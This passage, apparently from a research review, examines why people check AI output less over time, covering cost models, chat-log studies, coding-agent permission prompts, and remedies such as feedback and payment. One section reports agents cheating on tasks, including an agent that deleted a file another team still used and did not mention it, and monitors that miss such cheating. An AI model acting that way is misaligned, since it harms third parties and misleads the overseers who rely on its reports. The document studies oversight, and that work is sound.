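The two numbers differ because the average estimate can be low while a much higher error rate remains possible. After 116 clean outputs, the average estimate of the person in this example is no higher than the threshold, but they should still see about a 37% chance that the true error rate is above it. The average is that low only because the rate may also be far below the threshold. After 352 clean outputs, the chance that the rate is above the threshold falls to about 5%.

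The average error rate is enough for someone deciding whether to check the next draft, because the expected harm is proportional to it. The larger number is better for a manager who wants to end review for a whole team, since a wrong decision would affect every later draft and might go unnoticed for a long time.

Both numbers change greatly with the costs. The repair time is 10 minutes throughout this table.

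| Average search time | Cost of a missed error | Threshold | Clean outputs until the expected rate reaches it | Clean outputs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 10% | 8 | 29 |
| 5 minutes | 10 hours | 0.85% | 116 | 352 |
| 5 minutes | 100 hours | 0.083% | 1,196 | 3,588 |
| 30 seconds | 10 hours | 0.085% | 1,178 | 3,534 |

The smaller number also depends on what a person expects at the start. Under the counting formula for trust, someone who expects 98% of outputs to be correct, as firmly as if they had already seen 50 outputs, would reach the 0.85% threshold after 68 clean outputs. Someone who expects 70%, as firmly as if they had seen 10, would need 344.

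These calculations assume that an output has no errors if the person checking it finds none. But in the model, people check less as the AI improves, and near the threshold they find only about 15% of errors, so a run of outputs that looks clean to them is weak evidence. Even a person who found half of the errors would need about 700 seemingly clean outputs, instead of 352, to reach 95% confidence.

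### Do people weigh costs this way?

Many people say they stop checking when it is no longer worth the effort. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% of respondents said that high stakes prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answer. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering what would happen if it were wrong. Paying people for correct answers also made them ask for AI advice less often, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

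But higher stakes don't always lead to better checking. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures made of blocks, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some were told the disease was mild, while others were told it was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus. The second group took longer over each case but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure.

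The search model is consistent with this result if errors were so hard to find that extra time barely helped, but then it can't predict that higher stakes will reduce missed errors. Difficulty also varies a good deal between tasks. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, 86.4% of participants felt able to verify an AI's answer to a simple problem, and 59.1% felt able to verify its answer to a complex one. People who don't know how to check an answer may accept it however high the stakes are.

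To judge whether checking is worth the effort, people also need some idea of which outputs are likely to be wrong. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no information about the chatbot's uncertainty did not check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones. When the screen showed how uncertain the chatbot was about each answer as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. So people do check likely errors more often when something helps them identify those errors, but a subtle error in a fluent answer gives them no such help.

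### One error rate for many kinds of work

The calculations so far treat the AI's error rate as a single number, but an AI that rarely makes mistakes on routine work may make many on unusual work. Suppose it makes an error in 0.2% of routine drafts and 10% of unusual ones, and 4% of its drafts are unusual. Its overall error rate is about 0.6%, below the threshold in Lijo's example, so a person who goes by that rate will check nothing.

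They should have checked each unusual draft for about 12 minutes. By not checking, they lose about 42 minutes on average, after subtracting the time they save. Their clean run gives them little warning, because 116 drafts would include only about five unusual ones. A clean run is therefore useful evidence only about similar work, and people may not know which of their requests will be unusual for an AI.

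### Errors that someone else pays for

A reviewer who misses an error often loses very little by it. Suppose a missed error loses the company ten hours but the reviewer only one. The reviewer's threshold is then 10% instead of 0.85%. A reviewer acting in their own interest will stop checking an AI that makes an error in 9% of its drafts, and the company will lose ten hours to each missed error.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyze this conflict with a model of a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. In their main example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. They show that access to AI can make such a worker better off and the institution worse off, even if the worker has no biases and knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Workers who are good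 at finding errors tend to become more valuable with AI, while those who are bad at it may hand over the work and check little or nothing.

Their model also predicts abrupt changes. A small difference in skill or in the AI's quality can make a worker switch from doing the task alone to delegating all of it, or from verifying the output to not verifying it. In Lijo's model, by contrast, checking time shrinks smoothly to zero. In practice, people may well stop checking abruptly if each check takes some fixed effort, such as finding the right file, because a very short check is then no longer worth starting. They would seem to have suddenly lost interest, although their opinion of the AI had changed only slightly.

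### People who stop checking stop learning

In both models, the only benefit of a check is the error it might find today. But a check also helps a person estimate the AI's error rate and decide how much to check in the future. Both models therefore understate the value of checking, especially early on, when a person knows little about the AI, and after an update, when what they know may be out of date.

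This view also implies that people who underestimate an AI correct their mistake more easily than people who overestimate it. Someone who underestimates it will keep checking, find few errors and gradually become less suspicious. But someone who overestimates it may stop checking, and then they will learn of their mistake only if an error causes trouble that they hear about. They may not hear about it if the trouble falls on someone else.

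Some people will stop too early purely by chance. If an AI makes an error in 2% of its outputs, more than twice the threshold in Lijo's example, about one user in ten will see no errors in the first 116 outputs. A user who checked all 116 thoroughly and then stopped would have followed the calculation correctly but would miss every later error.

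## Does checking fall as the run of good output gets longer?

If people decide almost at once, a long run of good output should make little difference to whether they catch a late error. The other three views each give a reason why a long run might lead people to miss it. The evidence from language models covers single texts, conversations, work sessions and months of use, and checking doesn't decline at all of these scales.

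### Within one text

*RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) is a game that tests how long machine-written text can pass as human. Paid online workers read ten-sentence news passages one sentence at a time. A journalist wrote the beginning of each passage, and a language model took over at a random point. After every sentence, the workers said whether they thought a machine had written it. The researchers expected better models to fool people for more sentences, so that the number of sentences could serve as a measure of quality.

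Readers picked the exact sentence where machine-generated text began in 15.8% of 1,848 usable rounds, and their guesses came about two sentences late on average. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time could fool people, but "typically only for one or two sentences". Early guesses lower the two-sentence average, so readers who guessed late must have been fooled for somewhat longer.

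In a larger study, *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) collected 21,646 usable guesses from university students, mostly about text from GPT-2. The students found the exact sentence where the machine-generated text began 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their scores didn't drop as they played more rounds, even though they got faster and tended to score better when they took longer over a passage. Students who earned the same course credit whatever their score did about as well late as early. Students who had a guide to typical machine errors, and whose credit depended on their score, improved.

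Measuring quality by length had mixed success. Players did worse against the largest version of GPT-2 than against the smallest. But in a further round of the game, they did not do significantly worse against GPT-3, which is more than 100 times the size of the largest GPT-2.

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. The most reliable clues were sentences that defied common sense, were off topic or contradicted an earlier sentence, and current models seldom make such mistakes. Players also had to judge every sentence, so they couldn't stop checking as ordinary readers can. Recognizing that a machine wrote a sentence is also different from noticing that it is false.

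No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether people miss more errors late in a long AI answer, report or program than early in it. The nearest human evidence is the 2022 experiment on code review, in which reviewers were less likely to find one of two planted defects when its file came last. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, AI reviewers found errors most easily in the last third of a document and least easily in the middle third. A tiring person should do worst at the end, so these results are a poor substitute for an experiment with people.

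### Within one conversation

Real conversations provide far more data than these experiments. Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 conversations, where an exchange is a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some conversations came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect them. The others were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, and people had shared them publicly.

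An AI model labelled users' replies as checking if they asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if they carried on without visible doubt. It excluded about a quarter of the exchanges because the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't respond to one. Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer. Biswas and Lin call both kinds of reply scrutiny. A human reviewer examined samples of the labels and found that 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels were right, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

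In conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the share of replies showing scrutiny stayed relatively flat throughout. This is the most direct evidence on whether people question a chatbot less as a conversation continues, and it suggests that on average they don't. But the analysis measured position as a fraction of each conversation, so it grouped the middle of a six-exchange conversation with the middle of a sixty-exchange one. The average conversation also had only five exchanges, so few were long enough to show whether people relax after thirty good answers.

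A user who had just checked or challenged an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity than a user who had just accepted one. Doubting one answer may lead users to doubt the next, and accepting one may make the next easier to accept. Or users may be more doubtful throughout some conversations than others.

To tell these apart, Biswas and Lin compared each conversation only with itself, and the 25.5-point difference nearly disappeared. The estimate was −2.9 points across all conversations, about zero for those with at least five qualifying exchanges, and +3.9 for those with at least ten. Short conversations can bias such estimates. Correcting for this gave +7.6 points in the group with at least five, but the correction is unreliable when conversations are short. A second test shuffled the replies within each conversation to remove any effect of order. Before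 shuffling, users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 24.6 points more often than users who had just accepted one, and 18.3 points of that gap remained afterward. For checking, the gap was 13.6 points before shuffling and 10.8 after.

Most of the apparent persistence therefore came from differences between conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of the longer conversations, more than 70% of replies showed scrutiny. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in that group as those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%). Similarly, most participants in Yazan and colleagues' study opened web pages either for every question or for none. These results best fit the idea that people bring a habit of checking with them, or set their level of checking by the kind of task. They give little support to a decline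 in checking from one answer to the next.

Another result doesn't fit the idea that people check less when output is better. Among ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share with researchers, scrutiny ranged from 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for a later version of GPT-4o, a more capable model. The two models had different users and tasks, so this doesn't show that better answers cause more scrutiny.

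Transcripts don't record private checking, so a user who looks up a claim elsewhere, finds that it is right and moves on counts as accepting it. Only 1.33% of the qualifying answers contained a web address, so much of the checking probably started from a search engine and left no trace. The transcripts could look the same whether people shifted from asking the chatbot to searching the web as a conversation went on, or stopped doing both.

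Transcripts, like other logs, also don't show what share of errors users caught. Users who checked 28.7% of answers might have caught most of the errors or very few. Detection could even fall while the rate of checking stayed flat, if people kept asking "are you sure?" but paid less attention to the reply.

An exchange counts only if the user wrote back, so the data also exclude users who noticed an error and gave up, and users who were satisfied and stopped. Those who stayed may have done so because something was wrong. A conversation in which users doubt more than a quarter of the answers is hardly a run of good output, so a theory about the effects of such runs doesn't predict much about it.

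### Within one work session

Coding agents produce much longer runs. These are AI systems that can take actions, such as editing files and running commands on a person's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before each action, so a user may answer dozens of nearly identical prompts in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether checking falls as a run gets longer. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous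 commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated checker that Anthropic was testing blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length. So the later commands were probably no harder to recognize, and people were checking them less carefully. This study provides better evidence that checking fades than the conversation logs do, because its participants saw a known danger planted after a run of mostly harmless prompts.

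Anthropic's results don't show why testers refused the dangerous command less often after answering more prompts. Someone who has answered 50 prompts has also been working longer, so trust and tiredness would produce the same pattern. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the command. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start. The 5% refusal rate after 50 prompts also rests on few refusals. If detection fell steadily, an overall rate of 13.6% means at most about 300 testers saw the command that late, and about 15 of them refused it. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated checker, which gave it a reason to highlight poor human performance.

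Five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so most of the failures didn't depend on a long run of good output. This supports the view that people decide whether to check almost at once, or perhaps before they start. Testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs. The share who caught the command fell from 17% to 5%, which is a large proportional drop but small compared with the share who missed it from the beginning.

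Anthropic reports that actual users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness, and users may reject a plan just because they want something else. Still, if a good record had made users trust everything the agent produced, they wouldn't respond so differently to these two kinds of request. They may look harder where an objection is more likely to be worthwhile.

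About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. In these cases checking ends with a single click, which is the kind of abrupt change that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model predicts.

### Across weeks and months

Longer studies can rule out tiredness within a session, because people sleep in between. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people at intervals over four weeks. Participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. They also judged new items without the chatbot. The chatbot's help improved accuracy by 21%. But by the fourth week, accuracy without help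 had fallen about 15 percentage points from its starting level, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

The researchers classed about a fifth of the participants, or some 13 people, as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. Slowly growing trust should produce this pattern, and tiredness over a single evening can't explain it. But the label comes from a qualitative reading of participants' behavior, and it didn't apply to the other four fifths.

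The chatbot's record was also unusually good, because Rani and colleagues removed the 6 of their 55 news items that it misjudged. Participants discussed four items in each of three phases, so they saw about a dozen verdicts with few if any mistakes. Accepting the chatbot's guidance was usually the right decision, so the study can't show whether the people who became dependent would have missed an error. A control group without a chatbot would help explain the drop in unassisted accuracy, since people may have tried less hard by the fourth week.

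If the drop is real, it is an example of the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about. People who get worse at judging news on their own would need more time to verify an AI's verdict, so they would have more reason not to check. Roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better as their performance declined, so they might not realize how much their checks had weakened.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers many more people, over several months of ordinary work with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes the increase as gradual and thinks it reflects steadily growing trust. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just have learned how to change the setting.

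The figures support two of the views roughly equally. New users, who had little record to go on, ran about 20% of sessions without approvals, and that share rose by about another 20 points with experience. The increase took hundreds of sessions, which is consistent with the slow learning that Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju found. Even the most experienced users kept some form of approval in more than half of their sessions.

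Part of the increase may come from which users stayed long enough to reach 750 sessions. The study included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred from the start to let the agent run. To show that individuals changed, the analysis would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

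Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the next stop. Anthropic attributes the difference to how people supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, checking has fallen less than the drop in approvals suggests.

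But interruptions are a rough measure of checking. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. People also have more opportunity to interrupt an agent that doesn't stop for approval, since someone who approves every step can object by refusing one. The rise from 5% to 9% is compatible with closer supervision, the same supervision in a different form, or somewhat less supervision.

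Two other results from the same study bear on whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People should intervene less when less goes wrong. Across the company's other customers, people had some involvement in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks probably contain more errors, but they also have far more steps to approve, and each step is harder to judge. The effort of checking seems to have risen faster than its benefit.

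Yu, Jia and colleagues' study of code reviewers supports the same conclusion. Together, the long studies support learning from good results as an explanation more than tiredness. None of them included planted errors, so they show that people accept more output, but not whether they miss more errors.

### How long AI output stays clean

Whether fading does any harm depends on when the errors come. If every output has the same chance q of containing an error, regardless of the others, then the chance that n outputs in a row are clean is

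(1 − q)ⁿ

and the first error comes, on average, at output number 1/q. An AI with an error in 1% of its outputs makes its first one at the hundredth output on average.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't mention it. A person who checked only whether the space was free would have found nothing wrong.

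The table applies the formula to three leading models. The cheating rates are Gray Swan's, and the other columns follow from them.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Average position of first case | 20 clean runs in a row | 50 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 125th run | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 24th run | 43% | 12% | 1.5% |
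| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 12th or 13th run | 19% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

If people stopped checking after 50 clean runs, about two thirds of those using a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would reach that point before it first cheated, compared with one in eight of those using a model that cheats in 4.1%. The better model cheats much less often, but when it does, its user is more likely to have stopped checking. Even 4.1% is just below the 4.5% at which checking every line became worthwhile in the example from *Counting the Bandages*, although the harm from cheating could be very different.

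The table assumes that people notice the first case. If they notice only 13.6% of cases, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they will take much longer to find one. With a model that has a 4.1% rate, they will first notice a case at about the 179th run, on average, after missing about six others. With a 0.8% rate, they will first notice one at about the 919th. A series of runs can therefore seem clean for several times as long as it is clean, which is the same problem as in the gauge experiment.

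These are test scenarios, and the rates may not carry over to actual work. Faisal reports that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. A rate of 0.8% could also mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembled that one scenario would have about a 1% chance of seeing 20 clean runs in a row, and everyone else would see only clean runs.

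A run without cheating can still contain an ordinary mistake, so runs with neither are shorter than the table suggests. Tests can miss cheating as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for it with an automated monitor that may overlook some cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the results as lower bounds.

### An experiment that would isolate length

None of these studies varied the length of a clean run while holding everything else constant. An experiment would come close if it gave each of three groups of reviewers a different number of correct AI drafts, followed by one with a planted error.

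| Group | Clean drafts before the error | Drafts reviewed on the day of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | 20 | 21 |
| Long run over four days | 80 | 21 |
| Long run in one day | 80 | 81 |

The first two groups would be about equally tired when they reached the error, so if the second group caught it less often, the longer run would probably be why. The second and third groups would have seen the same run, so a difference between them would suggest an effect of tiredness. If people decide almost at once whether to check, all three groups should catch the error equally often.

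To test whether people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of missing an error, the experimenter could tell half of each group the AI's true error rate and the consequences of a missed error. A run of error-free drafts would then give them no new information, so people who were only weighing effort against risk would check as much after 80 drafts as after 20. If they still checked less, habit would be a better explanation. The experimenter would also need to log what people opened or looked up, as well as whether they caught the error.

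A drop in checking could still be due to the rarity of errors, because errors are rarer in a longer clean run. One solution is to add a group that reviews the same 80 drafts over four days but believes each comes from a different writer. Errors would be just as rare for this group, but its members would have no single writer to trust on the basis of past drafts.

Such an experiment needs many people because each person sees only one planted error. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's test, would require about 100 reviewers per group. The same chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 12% would require about 770 per group. The same method would work within a single long report. Some readers would get the error on page 2 and others on page 20, and half of each group would read the second half of the report first.

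## What brings checking back, and for how long

The four views imply different ways to get people checking again. If people decide at the outset whether to trust an AI, a later reminder will do little, and an obvious mistake early on is most likely to work. If checking fades as good results accumulate, any mistake that people notice should bring it back, and it should then fade slowly again. If attention has declined, a break should help more than a mistake. If checking is no longer worth the effort, people will resume when errors have worse consequences for them or checks take less time.

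Most experiments have tested only one or two of these remedies, usually in a single session, so they give better evidence of whether a remedy works than of how long its effect lasts.

### A visible mistake followed by a hidden one

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI's visible mistake makes people more alert to hidden ones. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

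They then had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and left a silent defect in the other two. Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic tests before submitting it, and they knew the tests covered only basic functions. When the agent failed visibly, the code failed the tests and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to calculate what each member of a club owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could find this defect by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

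Each of the two rounds had three tasks, one of each kind. Overall, participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They caught 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task separated the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful only briefly, though they call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

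The difference was barely significant (p = .046), and the 11 cases came from six people. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty (participants caught 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest). But the six people did the tasks in the same order in both rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of who they were.

Two other results suggest that these six people were less likely to catch defects in general. Participants who met the silent defect before the round's visible failure caught 39% of them. If the benefit of a failure had worn off, the six should have caught about the same share, but they caught far fewer. In the second round, after everyone had seen how their first three solutions turned out, the six caught at most one of five defects, while everyone else caught at least 17 of 30. One correct task is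 unlikely to explain such a large gap.

On average, visible failures made no clear difference. Participants caught 39% of silent defects before a round's visible failure and 40% after it. (The paper's counts of 12 and 1 catches give 37% rather than 40%, so it has probably left out one catch. One of its significance tests also fits 13 catches out of 24 better than 12.) The comparison is imperfect because by the second round, every participant had seen a visible failure in the first.

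### Feedback on missed errors

The feedback between rounds is a more promising remedy. Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) before it and 18 of 35 (51.4%) after it. Some of the later defects came two or three tasks after the feedback, so its effect may have lasted longer than the effect of a visible failure. But everyone received feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. One participant also concluded there might be "a trap in the questions", which people have less reason to suspect in ordinary work.

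After the feedback, participants checked about as often but more effectively. In both rounds, they went beyond the required tests for about 91% of the silent defects. Checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and participants recognized the defect in 54%, up from 31%. Only the increase in recognition was statistically clear.

Across both rounds, many checks had little chance of finding anything. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants only did something general, such as rerunning the example they were given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realize what the result meant.

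People also felt sure of code that was wrong. In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed after the feedback, averaging 4.17 before and 4.09 after. Anyone who checked only when they felt unsure would therefore have missed most of these defects.

Participants were better at judging how thorough they had been. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into fixing it.

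### Rejecting a system and checking it

A visible mistake can also make people stop using a system. In five experiments reported in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were generally less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with later evidence that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks.

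Algorithm aversion makes people rely less on a system but doesn't necessarily make them check it better. Dietvorst's participants could choose whose forecasts to use, but they couldn't verify a forecast before the outcome was known. Someone who abandons a coding agent after one bad experience avoids its future errors but also loses its correct work, and gets no better at telling the two apart. A subtle error also won't trigger aversion unless somebody discovers it.

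In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues measured how much people checked an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. All 24 participants knew that the aid could fail, but only half experienced failures during training. That half later checked significantly more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, though still not all of them. Experiencing failures therefore increased checking more than a warning alone did. However, the groups were small, and people who check more can still accept a wrong diagnosis.

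### Paying people to be right

If people stop checking because it isn't worth the effort, paying them for correct answers should make them check more. Shaw and Nave tested this in their research on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments used seven problems that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

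Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems and the obvious but wrong answer to others. The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of them without the chatbot. Those without it solved 46% of the problems, while those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot consulted it for just over half of the problems, and when its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

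These results show that the chatbot strongly influenced people, but "surrender" may be too strong a word in some cases. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach on their own, and participants without the chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. Some of those who "followed" a wrong answer may have worked on the problem themselves and made the same mistake.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

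| Share of problems solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Chatbot available and right | 69% | 81% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31% | 46% |

With payment and feedback, people did better in every row, and they improved most without the chatbot. The gap between having a faulty chatbot and having none therefore did not shrink: people did about 12 percentage points worse with the faulty chatbot when they had no payment or feedback, and 19 points worse when they had both. One problem per person is too little data to show that the gap grew. People seem to have thought harder in general, which included rejecting more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

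The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Feedback gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot whenever they followed its advice and got a problem wrong. Payment alone would have given them a reason to care about mistakes without helping them recognize any.

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested payment without feedback in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie, and could always decline to answer. In the first four experiments, some could also ask an AI for advice. In three of the five, some people earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the fourth experiment,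 which reminded people of these terms before every question.

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment reduced the number of questions on which people with the AI asked for its advice from 5.3 of six to 4.5. It also made them somewhat more accurate and more willing to admit ignorance, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it. Payment doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have overruled the advice more often when they had money at stake.

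Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so the experiments show how bad advice affects people, not how often AI misleads them. Several more advanced models often answered most of the questions correctly.

The researchers argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation. But participants didn't know it was usually wrong. They gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who reasonably expected an AI to know about films would answer every question. Payment gave participants a reason to be careful but no new information about the AI, which may be why it helped so little. The experiments also didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so they can't show whether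 payment brought back checking.

### When research makes people surer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Modulo Research, tested people who had been given a general warning that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time. The two-choice questions covered medicine, law and Lojban (an invented language), subjects most participants knew little about.

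In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with an older OpenAI model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still lower than they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Knowing about a possible £6 bonus, as some participants did, had no significant effect. But the bonus depended on whether another AI could improve by imitating how they questioned the chatbot, so it gave them little direct reason to get their own answers right.

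The second experiment is a much better test of what motivated people can do. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Few people check a chatbot's answers this thoroughly. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and 39 of them could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Yet on average the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and this was also true of those offered the bonus.

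Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Research that weighs the evidence correctly should lower confidence when averaged over many wrong answers, even though a person who searches for 20 minutes and finds nothing against one of them has good reason to feel surer of it. Because confidence rose instead, people probably gave too much weight to evidence that supported the AI, or found misleading sources.

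Participants' scores suggest that most of them agreed with the AI most of the time. They averaged 73% to 74%, with little variation between people, and would have scored 75% by always agreeing. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Seeing the AI's answer first may therefore lower the best researchers' scores and raise the worst researchers' scores, though ten people are too few to be sure.

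In the first experiment, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before talking with the AI. They moved less toward the AI's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and the benefit emerged from an unplanned analysis.

### Skill, seniority and AI training

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but only up to a point. They should need less prompting to check, since they can recognize more errors and verify a doubtful claim faster. Yet in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from just over 80% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and to 25% among moderately experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists fell to 20%. Moderate experience therefore gave almost no protection, and even the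 most experienced group lost nearly half its accuracy.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found a much larger effect of seniority. The more advanced trainee radiologists had less than a tenth the odds of automation bias that the less advanced trainees had. However, only 20 trainees took part, and the researchers say larger studies should confirm the result.

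Programming skill also mattered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People who often delegate work to AI may learn how to get results from it without learning to find its mistakes.

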